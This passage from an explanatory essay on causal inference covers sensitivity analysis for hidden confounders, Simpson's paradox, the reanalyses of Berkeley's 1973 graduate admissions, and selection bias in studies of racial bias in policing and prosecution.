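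f₀(B) + delta × f₁(B) = 0

where f₀ and f₁ are cubic polynomials whose other coefficients come from the data and the assumed explained share. If we choose a value for τ, and therefore for B, we can solve for a single delta. But if we choose a delta, we have to solve a cubic equation for B, which can have three solutions. As delta moves away from zero, a new solution can appear far from the original estimate and on the other side of zero.

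The limit of 1 follows from the cubic terms, which are −cB³ in f₀ and +cB³ in f₁, with the same positive constant c. Rearranging the equation gives delta = −f₀(B)/f₁(B), which approaches cB³/cB³ = 1 as B becomes very large in either direction. Very large positive and negative effects are therefore both compatible with values of delta close to 1. So whatever the original estimate, some effect of the opposite sign requires a delta no further from zero than 1, or only negligibly further. Masten and Poirier call the smallest delta that allows a change of sign the sign change breakdown point. They prove that it can never exceed 1 unless the researcher adds further assumptions, so by the usual standard no result would have a robust sign.

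In these extreme solutions, the hidden variable U explains almost all the variation in S that the recorded controls do not. The regression then has very little variation left to separate the effect of S from that of U, so both coefficients can become huge.

Masten and Poirier's main example is a study by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth of 229 German towns and cities, which found that the Nazi party gained more members where there were more clubs and associations per inhabitant, with a coefficient of 0.17. If the full regression explained all the variation in party membership, an effect of exactly zero would require a delta of −32, meaning hidden selection 32 times as strong as recorded selection and in the opposite direction. Yet a negative effect of about the same order of magnitude as the original estimate becomes possible at a delta of 0.586. If delta may be anything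 from −1 to 1, the possible coefficients include every number below −0.0855 and every number from 0.0432 to 1.8947, but none in between, so the effect could be negative even though it could not be exactly zero.

The two thresholds often differ in published research. Masten and Poirier examined 58 applications from leading economics journals. In more than half of the regressions that were robust by the usual standard, the reported delta could be read as the sign-change threshold only if the researchers already knew the sign. None of the papers in their separate survey reported the sign-change threshold, although one described its delta as the amount of selection needed "to reverse the sign of the results".

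### Limiting the size of the bias

Masten and Poirier's remedy is to rule out implausibly large biases. The researcher chooses a limit M, requires the true coefficient to lie within M of the estimate, and finds the smallest delta that allows a change of sign. For example, if an extra year of schooling goes with 10% higher earnings, setting M at ten times this estimate allows true effects from roughly −90% to +110%, which still includes almost any effect an economist would believe. M must be larger than the estimate, because otherwise the assumption alone would determine the sign.

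The results for the German towns depend heavily on the assumed explanatory power of the full regression.

| Limit on the bias | Smallest delta for a change of sign, if the full regression explains everything | The same, if it explains 1.3 times as much as the recorded variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.953 |
| 10 times the estimate | 0.586 | 0.954 |
| 3 times the estimate | 0.586 | 1.476 |
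| 2 times the estimate | 0.676 | 2.829 |
| *Delta for an effect of exactly zero (absolute value)* | *32.0* | *331.5* |

Limiting the bias to twice the estimate restores a fairly robust result under the weaker assumption about explanatory power, but hardly helps under the stronger one. Across 29 regressions that economists would usually call robust, the median delta needed to reduce the effect to zero was 2.46, using the 1.3 rule. The median needed to change its sign was 1.21, even with the bias limited to ten times the estimate. Masten and Poirier recommend plotting all the coefficients that remain possible as the limit on delta rises, so that readers can see any jump.

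Another reason for caution about treating 1 as a natural benchmark is that delta compares two ratios, so a common factor cancels, as Cinelli and Hazlett pointed out. Suppose there is one recorded control and one hidden variable, measured on comparable scales. Delta is exactly 1 if the hidden variable is ten times as strongly related to both S and the outcome as the control is, and also if it is only a tenth as strongly related to both. Cinelli and Hazlett instead measure the hidden variable by the share of the remaining variation in S and in the outcome that it explains. These measures are easier to use in an audit where the direction of bias is the main question, because their thresholds for zero and for a change of sign coincide.

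### When a hidden cause cannot reverse the split table

Some assumptions about a hidden variable protect the sign however strong that variable is. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan consider a treatment, an outcome and a grouping variable that show Simpson's paradox, and suppose that an unrecorded common cause C lies behind all three. They assume that, once C is fixed, the grouping variable is independent of the treatment and outcome taken together:

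P(treatment, outcome, group | C) = P(treatment, outcome | C) × P(group | C)

If all four variables are binary, conditioning on C provably always gives the same direction of association as the split table. The analyst does not need to observe C or know its strength.

Suppose that in the medical table, sex doesn't influence treatment or recovery, but is correlated with an unrecorded genetic trait that affects both. Suppose also that 95% of people with the trait are men and 95% of people without it are women. From the table, we can then calculate that 61% of treated people with the trait recover, against 78% of untreated people with it. Among people without the trait, the figures are 13% and 29%. The treatment looks about 17 points worse in each group, compared with ten points worse when we split by sex. Splitting by sex removes only part of the distortion, because sex is an imperfect proxy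 for the trait. Removing the rest moves the result further in the same direction.

The algebra is simplest in a parallel theorem for normally distributed variables. Let a be the covariance of treatment and outcome when C is fixed, and h the covariance that C adds. The pooled covariance is a + h. Conditioning on the grouping variable changes it to a + εh, where ε is between 0 and 1. If a + h is positive and a + εh is negative, then h must be positive and a must be negative, so the split data show the true sign.

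The theorem fails if C can take three values. Some three-valued causes support the split table, some support the pooled table, and others give different directions at different values of C. This is a serious limitation, because few plausible confounders have only two values. Applicants' preparation, for instance, varies by degree.

*Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) shows the same sensitivity to the number of values a hidden confounder can take, using data from a job-training programme. It assumes that people belong to a small number of hidden types and that outcomes within each type follow a normal distribution. The data are compatible with two, three or four types. With two types, the average effect of training must be either 0.28 or 0.56, both positive. With three or four, the analysis gives only a version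 of the wide worst-case bounds that allow for almost any hidden confounder.

The theorem requires the independence condition even when the hidden cause C has only two values, and a case like Berkeley's may not meet it. There the "treatment" is sex and the grouping variable is department. If sex affects which department people choose, men and women with the same value of C will still choose differently, so department is not independent of sex once C is fixed. At the invented university, preparation had only two values, but 90% of prepared men and 40% of prepared women applied to department 1. The table split by department showed a preference for women where there was a penalty against them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the example does not meet the independence condition.

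Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan exclude cases where the treatment affects the grouping variable and recommend the pooled table for them. That table gives at best the total effect of sex, not the direct effect.

Their COVID-19 example shows how much the conclusion depends on the premise. Early in the pandemic, 7.6% of people aged 60 or over with a recorded infection died in Italy, compared with 6.1% in China, but China had the higher death rate both at ages 60 to 79 and at 80 or over. An earlier analysis treated age as a mediator between country and death, used the pooled figures and concluded that Italy had done worse. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan suggest that the quality of health care affects both a country's age structure and its death rates. If quality has only two levels and meets their condition, the theorem implies that China did worse. We cannot tell from the death rates alone which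 account is right, and if health care were graded at three levels instead of two, the theorem would no longer support either conclusion.

### How common are reversals?

The simulated frequencies of Simpson's paradox mentioned earlier range from about 1.7% to 4.3% because they depend on the prior, the probability distribution the researcher chooses for drawing the shares of each table's eight cells. If every possible set of shares is equally likely, 1.66% of tables show a full reversal. A standard alternative that produces more uneven tables gives 2.67%. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan's prior favours still more uneven tables and gives 4.29%. They chose it because its form stays the same when cells are merged. This is mathematically convenient, but it is no reason to expect real admissions or police records to follow that prior.

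In real admissions records, men and women often apply to different departments with different admission rates, and a reversal needs both of these associations. The number of possible splits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises as a difficulty, can greatly affect the chance of finding a reversal. If an auditor tried 20 independent splits, each with a 4.3% chance of showing a reversal, the chance of finding at least one would be 58%. Real splits overlap, so this figure is only an illustration.

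The simulations also count only reversals that appear when someone splits the data by a recorded variable, so they don't estimate how often a hidden confounder gives the association in the split table the wrong sign.

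## Did Berkeley discriminate against women in 1973?

For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women completed applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. According to the *Mediation* chapter of *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018), associate dean Eugene Hammel noticed the gap and called in the statistician Peter Bickel because he wanted to look into it before anyone else asked about it.

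*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) defined bias as an association between sex and admission too strong to be due to chance, and discrimination as "the exercise of decision influenced by the sex of the applicant" when sex has no bearing on qualifications. Admissions records can show bias directly, but inferring discrimination from bias requires assumptions about the applicants.

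### From a shortfall of 277 women to a surplus of 60

Berkeley admitted 41% of all 12,763 applicants. At that rate, 1,771 women would have got in, but only 1,494 did, a shortfall of 277. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

Individual departments made the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for which ones were responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of only 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64.

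The overall gap in admission rates arose because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. The correlation between a department's admission rate and the share of men among its applicants, weighted by department size, was 0.56. In the 17 largest departments it was 0.65.

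Bickel and colleagues therefore recalculated the expected number of women, using each department's own admission rate:

expected women = Σ_d (women applying to d) × (admission rate of d)

This gives about 1,434, and Berkeley admitted 1,494 women, 60 more than expected. The original shortfall is the 337 by which women's choice of departments lowered the expected number, minus the 60 extra women the departments admitted. A difference of 60 in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. For the four preceding years the same calculation gave +24, −4, +25 and +7, all well within the range of chance.

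A campus total can hide departments that discriminate in opposite directions, so Bickel and colleagues also combined five years of records for each of 94 departments. Two had admitted suspiciously few women, one 16 fewer than expected and the other 40 fewer. Another two had admitted suspiciously few men. In most cases that favoured women, the admissions committees appeared to be making up for long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

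Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees "seem quite fair on the whole" and that schooling and socialisation had steered women towards crowded fields. They warned that federal agencies relying on the pooled figures would have felt justified in withholding research money from the university. Pearl and Mackenzie describe the departments as consistently favouring women. This overstates the finding, since most of the 85 showed no significant difference in either direction.

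### The assumption about qualifications

The 1975 analysis assumes that "in any given discipline male and female applicants do not differ" in intelligence, skill, qualifications, promise or any other legitimate ground for admission. This assumption is stronger than assuming that men and women are equally able in general, because it is about applicants who have already chosen the same department.

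In the omitted-variable formula, the assumption means that the imbalance δ is zero for every qualification, so there is no omitted-variable bias. The invented university violates this assumption. Bickel and colleagues assumed there was no hidden confounder of the kind that can make a university look fair when it penalises women.

They knew that test scores and undergraduate grades could in principle check the assumption, but thought the practical difficulties were enormous. Later they called it "clearly false in its most extensive sense", because men and women had not had equal preparation for some fields, especially in mathematics. They used this to explain why women applied where they did. Departments that required more mathematics admitted a larger share of their applicants, perhaps partly because people without the mathematics applied to the others instead.

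But unequal preparation also affects the comparison within a department. If the women who applied to engineering were unusually strong in mathematics, equal admission rates there could be a sign of discrimination.

Even a small imbalance could account for the surplus of 60, which is 1.4% of the women who applied. At the invented university, good preparation raised an applicant's chance of admission by 40 percentage points. With the same effect at Berkeley, the surplus would disappear if the share of women who were well prepared was, on average, 3.5 points higher than the share of all applicants to the same department. The 1975 figures are good evidence that the pooled gap came mostly from women applying to more selective departments, but they can't rule out a modest penalty within departments.

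### Kruskal's letter

William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, made this objection in an exchange of letters with Bickel, published in Fairley and Mosteller's *Statistics and Public Policy* in 1977. Kruskal pointed out that an unrecorded variable, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. He imagined two departments that admit all in-state men and all out-of-state women, and reject everyone else.

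Pearl and Mackenzie describe this rule without giving Kruskal's counts, but we can apply it to a pair of fictional departments in the 1975 article, which Bickel and colleagues named "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics admits 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women. Social warfare admits 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women. Each department admits the same proportion of both sexes, and the article presents both as absolutely fair. Kruskal's rule would produce the same totals if the applicants came from these places:

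| | In-state men (all admitted) | Out-of-state men (all refused) | In-state women (all refused) | Out-of-state women (all admitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Social warfare | 50 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Both | 250 | 300 | 400 | 250 |

Every applicant here would have received the opposite decision if the committee had thought they were of the other sex. The rule helps women from outside the state and harms women from within it, but the harm is greater overall. If both departments applied the men's rule to women, they would admit 400 women instead of 250. Adjusting for both department and residence, with weights taken from all 1,200 applicants, gives admission rates of 54% for men and 46% for women.

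According to Pearl and Mackenzie, the gap reversed twice in Kruskal's own version. Women had the lower admission rate overall, the higher rate after adjustment for department, and the lower rate after adjustment for both department and residence.

No real department is likely to have used such a rule, but Kruskal needed only one possible case to show that equal rates within departments do not establish fairness. He doubted that any study without a randomised experiment could clear Berkeley, and called the problem "perhaps insoluble".

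Bickel asked in reply, "What do we mean by bias?" He also said that conditioning on a decision-making unit, such as a department, differs from conditioning on a criterion for the decision, such as residence. This distinction has some administrative value, because a university can hold a department responsible for its decisions but can't hold a state of residence responsible. But Kruskal's objection was about comparability, and a department's male and female applicants don't become comparable because the department makes the decisions.

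### Pearl's reading of the case

Pearl and Mackenzie treat discrimination as a direct effect of sex on admission. They cite a 1996 US court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the judges asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. On this definition, any effect of sex that comes through applicants' choice of department does not count as discrimination by the committees, though whether it should is a separate question. If no unrecorded factor affects both choice of department and admission, splitting the applicants by department gives the direct effect, and Bickel and colleagues were right to do it.

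Kruskal's graph adds the arrows residence → department and residence → admission. Department is now a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path from sex to admission through residence. Pearl and Mackenzie use the term "Mediation Fallacy" for the error of conditioning on a mediator when one should hold it constant. Holding department constant would mean assigning everyone to the same department and then varying only the sex on the application form. Comparing the men and women who chose that department gives the same answer only when no hidden variable confounds department and admission.

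There are two ways to define the direct effect here. The controlled direct effect is the difference that the stated sex would make if everyone had to apply to one particular department, so each department has its own. Pearl and Mackenzie think this a strange experiment to run at a university, because a history committee would not know what to do with an applicant whose best grade was in electromagnetic waves. Pearl (2001) had developed definitions that do not require fixing variables in this way. For the natural direct effect, applicants go to the departments they prefer, and only the sex stated on the form changes. Without a hidden confounder, the effect for women is

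Σ_d [P(admitted | woman, d) − P(admitted | man, d)] × P(d | woman)

We can calculate this for the six largest departments, using figures from Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
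| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

If the women had applied to the same departments but been listed as men, about 555 of them would have been admitted, compared with the 557 who were. The natural direct effect for women is therefore almost zero. Freedman and colleagues instead weight the departments by their total number of applicants, and get an average admission rate of 43% for women and 39% for men. Almost all of this four-point advantage comes from department A, which received a fifth of all applications but only 6% of the women's. So even without hidden confounders, the size of the apparent preference for women depends on which applicants are used to weight the departments.

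### A test that allows for a hidden confounder

Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six departments using a graph that takes Kruskal's objection into account. In this graph, sex affects choice of department and may also affect admission directly. Department affects admission, and a hidden variable may affect both. The order of events rules out backward arrows, such as one from the admission decision to the choice of department. They also assume that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission, and that nothing has distorted the pool of applicants.

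They then ask whether the same graph without the arrow from sex to admission could have produced the data. This arrow represents a direct influence of sex on the decision, so if it is absent, the university does not discriminate in the sense at issue. They prefer this standard to a natural direct effect of zero, because that effect is an average and could be zero even if one department favoured men and another favoured women.

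Without the arrow from sex to admission, the graph has the form of an instrumental-variable model, with sex as the instrument, department as the treatment and admission as the outcome. An instrument affects a treatment, can affect the outcome only through that treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Researchers usually assume that they have an instrument and use it to estimate the effect of the treatment. Bhadane and colleagues instead test the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect on admission.

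Pearl showed in 1995 that an instrumental-variable model restricts the data even if the hidden confounder can be anything at all. To see why, take any department d and suppose that sex has no direct effect on its decisions. Let a be the proportion of all applicants to the university whom d would admit if they applied there. Because sex is unrelated to the hidden variable, a is the same for men and for women. The men who actually apply to d and get in are some of the men whom d would admit, so they make up at most a of all men. The women who apply to d and do not get in make up at most 1 − a of all women. Adding these together gives

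P(d, admitted | man) + P(d, refused | woman) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. These are the instrumental-variable inequalities, and every department must satisfy both.

The data are a finite sample, so Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequalities with a Bayesian method. Their prior treated every possible set of shares for the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision as equally likely. They updated it with the Berkeley counts and drew a million sets of shares from the resulting distribution. None violated the inequalities. The probability that the true shares satisfy the inequalities is therefore above 99.999%, and other priors gave the same answer.

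### Why "undecidable" does not mean "fair"

Bhadane and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from these data whether Berkeley's admissions were fair. A violation of the inequalities would have been evidence of discrimination, given the other assumptions in the graph. They prove that whenever the data satisfy the inequalities, some model without the arrow from sex to admission reproduces the data exactly. But models with the arrow can reproduce the data too, and one would have to rule out all of them to show that Berkeley was fair.

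The test could not have found discrimination at Berkeley. The share of all male applicants whom a department admits can't exceed the share who apply to it, and the same is true of the women it refuses. So the left-hand side of the inequality can't exceed the share of men applying to the department plus the share of women applying. This total is largest for department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. Even if C had admitted every man and refused every woman, the left-hand side would have been only 0.44. Given where people applied, no decisions by any of the six departments could have violated the inequalities, so the near-certainty of the Bayesian result is not evidence of how the committees behaved.

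Bhadane and colleagues got a similar result from a second data set, which covered 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university. Between 2011 and 2021, the university awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the Berkeley gap, this one remains when students are compared within academic fields. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounder of field and distinction would therefore conclude that the awards were unfair. When Bhadane and colleagues allow for one, the verdict is again "undecidable". Because distinctions are so rare, the data here too were very unlikely to violate the inequalities. A violation would have required more than 93% of the women, or more than 96% of the men, to be in a single field.

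Equal admission rates would not prove fairness even without a hidden confounder. Suppose a committee tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. It admits half of each sex, but each applicant's result depends on his or her sex. Bhadane and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Comparing rates can't detect this discrimination, because the direct effect of sex on the admission rate is zero.

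### How wide the bounds are

The bounds introduced earlier for the invented university are very wide when applied to the Berkeley data. Department A admitted 89 of the 108 women who applied. Those 89 are 4.9% of the 1,835 women who applied to the six departments, and the 19 it rejected are another 1.0%. Nobody knows how department A would have treated the other 1,727 women, so if all 1,835 had applied there, their admission rate could have been anywhere from 4.9% to 99.0%.

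Department A admitted 512 of the 2,691 men (19.0%) and refused 313 (11.6%). If all the men had applied there, their admission rate could have been anywhere from 19.0% to 88.4%. For women, the range is 4.9% to 99.0%. The direct effect of being a woman could therefore be anywhere from about −84 percentage points (4.9 − 88.4) to about +80 (99.0 − 19.0). The ranges for the other departments are similar.

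| Department | Women's admission rate minus men's | Possible direct effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 points | −84 to +80 |
| B | +5 points | −91 to +86 |
| C | −3 points | −81 to +74 |
| D | +2 points | −82 to +82 |
| E | −4 points | −90 to +82 |
| F | +1 point | −86 to +82 |

The width of each range, in percentage points, is 200 minus the percentage of men who apply to the department and minus the percentage of women who do. Few people apply to any one department, so the data contain little information about what would happen if everyone did.

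The extremes are hardly believable. For the direct effect in department A to be −84 points, the department would have to be willing to admit every man who applied elsewhere and no woman who did, although it admitted 82% of the women who applied to it. A smaller penalty is easier to believe, because only 6% of the women applied to department A, compared with 31% of the men, so the women may have been a much more select group. Still, if good preparation raised the chance of admission by 40 points, the share of applicants who were well prepared would have to be more than 50 points higher among the women than among the men to turn a 20-point advantage into a penalty. In departments C to F, where the gaps are four points or less, a difference of about ten points in that share could be enough to give the direct effect the opposite sign from the gap.

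### Six departments and a selected pool

The reanalysis covers only the six largest departments, which received 4,526 of the 12,763 applications. Freedman and colleagues describe them as typical of the campus, except that the pooled gap is larger, with 45% of men and 30% of women admitted. Adding the other departments would make the test less informative, because each of the six would have a smaller share of all applicants and the others are smaller still. The inequalities would be even harder to violate and the bounds even wider.

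The pool of applicants is a more serious limit. Berkeley received about 15,000 applications, some of which the applicants later withdrew or moved to another term, and many potential students never applied. If women with modest records were less likely to apply than men with similar records, sex and preparation would be related among the applicants before anyone chose a department. Bhadane and colleagues' graph does not allow for such a relation. In the counts for the two fictional departments, 62% of the women and 45% of the men live in the state, so sex is related to residence and Kruskal's rule also falls outside the graph.

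Bhadane and colleagues point out that allowing for selection would not change their verdict, because it only adds to the models that could explain the data. The numerical bounds, however, do depend on there being no selection. Selection could also hide discrimination that no comparison of admission rates would reveal. If a department's reputation discouraged some women from applying, those women would not appear in its records.

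## Why do police records support opposite conclusions about racial bias?

Admissions records leave out people who never applied. Police records have a larger gap, because officers usually record nothing about people they watch but don't stop. Researchers who ask whether officers use more force against minority civilians can therefore normally compare only people who were stopped. Race may affect who gets stopped, and so may things that officers don't write down, such as how threatening a person seemed. Those impressions can also affect whether an officer then uses force. Being stopped is therefore a collider, and any analysis of these records alone conditions on it.

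Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that the usual comparison of stopped minority and white civilians understates bias. Reanalyzing New York data, they attribute about 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians to race, compared with about 10% under the usual method. Other researchers have defended the usual comparison, at least for some decisions.

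### Jaywalking and assault

Knox and colleagues imagine officers who stop white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. To see how this affects police records, suppose that in a similar, invented case officers see 1,000 minority and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 200 are committing assault, 300 are jaywalking and the rest are doing nothing unusual. Officers stop everyone who is committing assault, but they stop only the minority jaywalkers.

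| | Force against minority civilians | Force against white civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 100 of 200 stops (50%) | 80 of 200 stops (40%) |
| Jaywalking | 60 of 300 stops (20%) | No stops (10% if officers had made them) |
| All recorded stops | 160 of 500 (32%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

In the records, officers use force eight percentage points less often against minority civilians than against others. Yet in either type of stop, they are ten points more likely to use force against a minority civilian, and they also stop more minority civilians. If the records listed the offence, a researcher could compare stops for the same offence, such as assault. But stops may differ largely in the officer's own suspicion or mood, which no control variable captures.

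### Four effects of race

Knox and colleagues define an encounter as any sighting of a civilian by an officer. The effect of race is how the outcome would differ if a comparable person of another race had been in the same place, behaving in the same way. This leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Even so, researchers studying force might be trying to measure any of at least four effects.

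| Effect | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect in all encounters | Force if every civilian seen were a minority civilian, and if every one were white | +8 points |
| Total effect among recorded stops | The same, but only for encounters that led to a stop | +14 points |
| Total effect among minority stops | Force against stopped minority civilians, and force if they had been white | +16 points |
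| Controlled direct effect among recorded stops | Force against a minority and a white civilian if officers had to stop both | +10 points |

We calculate the three total effects with no force against a white jaywalker, because officers would not have stopped him. We calculate the controlled direct effect as if officers had stopped him anyway, in which case they would have used force 10% of the time. All four effects are positive, although the difference in the records is −8 points. Knox and colleagues complain that researchers rarely make clear in published studies which effect they are estimating.

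### How the correction works

The correction rests on four assumptions:

- **Reporting:** officers use no force without making a stop that appears in the records.
- **One-way bias:** officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian go.
- **Severity:** for civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
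- **Comparability:** once the recorded circumstances are held fixed, officers meet minority and white civilians in similar situations.

Knox and colleagues do not insist that the comparability assumption is true. Their point is that selection causes trouble even if it is.

Let m be the rate of force among stopped minority civilians, w the rate among stopped white civilians, and ρ the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. If the stopped minority civilians had all been white, officers would have stopped only 1 − ρ of them and used force against those at the rate w. The total effect among minority stops is therefore

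m − (1 − ρ)w = (m − w) + ρw

In the example, ρ is 300/500 = 0.6, so the effect is −8 + 0.6 × 40 = 16 points. The usual comparison omits ρw, so it is too low by that amount whenever officers make some stops because of race and use some force against white civilians.

The total effect among all recorded stops also depends on how often officers would have used force against the stopped white civilians if they had been minority civilians. This rate can't be calculated from the records, because they don't distinguish the minority stops that officers would have made regardless of race from the rest. Under the severity assumption, the rate is at least m, or 32%. It is at most m/(1 − ρ), or 80%, which would be the rate if all the recorded force against minority civilians had occurred in stops that officers would have made regardless of race. The total effect must therefore lie between 9 and 23 points,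 a range that includes the true value of 14.

The police records place almost no limit on ρ, because any value from zero up to, but not including, one could have produced the same data. Any estimate of ρ therefore has to come from other sources.

### The New York reanalysis

New York police recorded about five million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used these records to estimate racial differences in police use of force short of shootings, controlling for precinct, time, behaviour and many other factors. Knox and colleagues kept Fryer's regression models and added their correction. To estimate ρ, they used an earlier study by Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss, which compared stops with the previous year's arrests in each racial group. They calculated from its results that 32% of stops of Black civilians and 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians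 would not have happened if the civilians had been white. A different method, based on how often stops produced evidence of the suspected crime, gave a minimum of 34% for Black civilians.

| New York, 2003–2013 | Usual comparison | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of race | About 10,000 | About 56,000 |
| Uses of any force against them because of race | About 75,000 | About 307,000 |
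| The same, as a share of all force against them | 10% | 39% |

These figures are total effects among minority stops. For all recorded stops, the analysis gives only bounds. With full controls, the usual comparison found 3.9 extra handcuffings per 1,000 encounters with Black civilians and 0.4 with Hispanic civilians, while the corrected lower bounds were 15.5 and 13.0.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo have since corrected two mistakes. *Erratum* (2020) changed one lower bound quoted in the text, for pushing Hispanic suspects against a wall, from 26 to 22 per 1,000 encounters. *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the table of bounds for Black civilians. The amount added to the lower bound is proportional to ρ, so the 15.5 should fall to about 14.5. Knox and colleagues say the second correction changes none of their substantive conclusions, which seems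 right. The source of ρ is a bigger worry. The Gelman study used stops from 1998 and 1999, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they may also reflect discrimination. Knox and colleagues think this makes 32% an underestimate.

### The prosecutor's decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, ask a narrower question about what happens after an arrest, when a prosecutor reads the case file and decides whether to bring charges. They define the effect of race on this decision as the change in the charging rate if the file stated a different race and everything else stayed the same. The arrest may itself have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the prosecutor's perception of race cannot have affected who was arrested.

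Estimating this effect requires a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1

Here M = 1 means that police arrested the person, Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, X is the recorded content of the case, and Y(z) is the charging decision if the prosecutor perceived race z. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". In words, among arrested people with the same recorded case features, those perceived as Black and those perceived as white would be charged at the same rate if the file gave the same race for all of them. Each combination of features must also include both Black and white people. The researcher can then compare charging rates within each combination and average the differences.

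Gaebler and colleagues simulated a county in which officers discriminate in their arrests and sometimes in their reports. A suspect's behaviour affects the arrest, but the prosecutor knows about it only through the officer's report. When the analysis included the report and the suspect's criminal history, it recovered the true effect of race on charging, however discriminatory the arrests were. When the analysis left out the report, it underestimated discrimination by the prosecutor.

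They then analysed felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. In the 25,918 arrests used for the race comparison, prosecutors charged 51% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for alleged offence, criminal history, location and other features, the rate for Black suspects was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. In a similar analysis, prosecutors charged men 2.5 points more often than comparable women.

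This study assumes subset ignorability but cannot test it. Because the data lacked some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, Gaebler and colleagues used Cinelli and Hazlett's sensitivity analysis. A hidden confounder as strong as criminal history could not change the sign of the race estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offence or the district could. In an extreme case, with a confounder as strong as all the recorded features other than the offence, the estimated effect could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging, which is reasonable if the case data are nearly complete. However, the estimate is so close to zero that it gives little indication of the direction of any remaining bias, and it does not measure discrimination in the arrests.

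### Must two errors cancel?

An earlier version of the Gaebler paper presented its argument as a defence of discrimination studies in general, including studies of police use of force. In their rejoinder, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) accept that subset ignorability would justify the usual comparison but argue that it is very unlikely to hold for use of force.

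In the jaywalking example, if officers perceived everyone they stopped as a minority civilian, they would use force against 32% of the people in the minority stops and 50% of those in the white stops, all of whom committed assault. Subset ignorability requires these rates to be equal, so it fails here. Since no stops are aimed only at white civilians, the rates could be equal only if officers used force against jaywalkers as often as against people committing assault.

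The two groups of encounters might also have differed from the start, which would violate the comparability assumption. The estimate would then be unbiased only if the omitted-variable bias exactly cancelled the selection bias. In the example, assaults by minority civilians would have to be so much more dangerous that officers used force in 95% of them instead of 50%. Knox and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" condition and point out that it has probability zero if the quantities involved vary smoothly.

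The same is true of almost any exact equality, so the argument does not show how large the error is. The condition can also hold without coincidence. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in a revised version of *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, list causal graphs in which it holds automatically. It holds if race does not affect stops, or if no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the later decision. The second is believable for a prosecutor who sees only a file that the researcher also has. It is much harder to believe when the same officer makes both decisions, perhaps seconds apart, with the same suspicions in mind. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that force by a single officer is a difficult case, because it is hard to imagine changing the stopped person's perceived race between the two decisions.

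### When the records overstate bias

In their rejoinder, Knox and colleagues also refer readers to work by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys on how changing their assumptions affects the selection bias. The error can be in the opposite direction if, for example, diligent officers make many stops and use little force, while lazy officers make few stops but are very violent towards the minority civilians they stop.

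| | Diligent officers | Lazy officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a minority civilian | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of stopping a white civilian | 50% | 10% |
| Force against stopped minority civilians | 20% | 90% |
| Force against stopped white civilians | 10% | 10% |

If each type of officer meets 1,000 minority and 1,000 white civilians, the records show force against 300 of 800 stopped minority civilians (37.5%) and 60 of 600 stopped white civilians (10%), a difference of about 0.28. The controlled direct effect is 0.10 in the 1,100 stops by diligent officers and 0.80 in the 300 stops by lazy ones, which averages to 0.25 across all recorded stops. The usual comparison of force rates therefore overstates the average controlled direct effect, as well as the total effect among recorded stops (0.26) and the total effect in all encounters (0.12).

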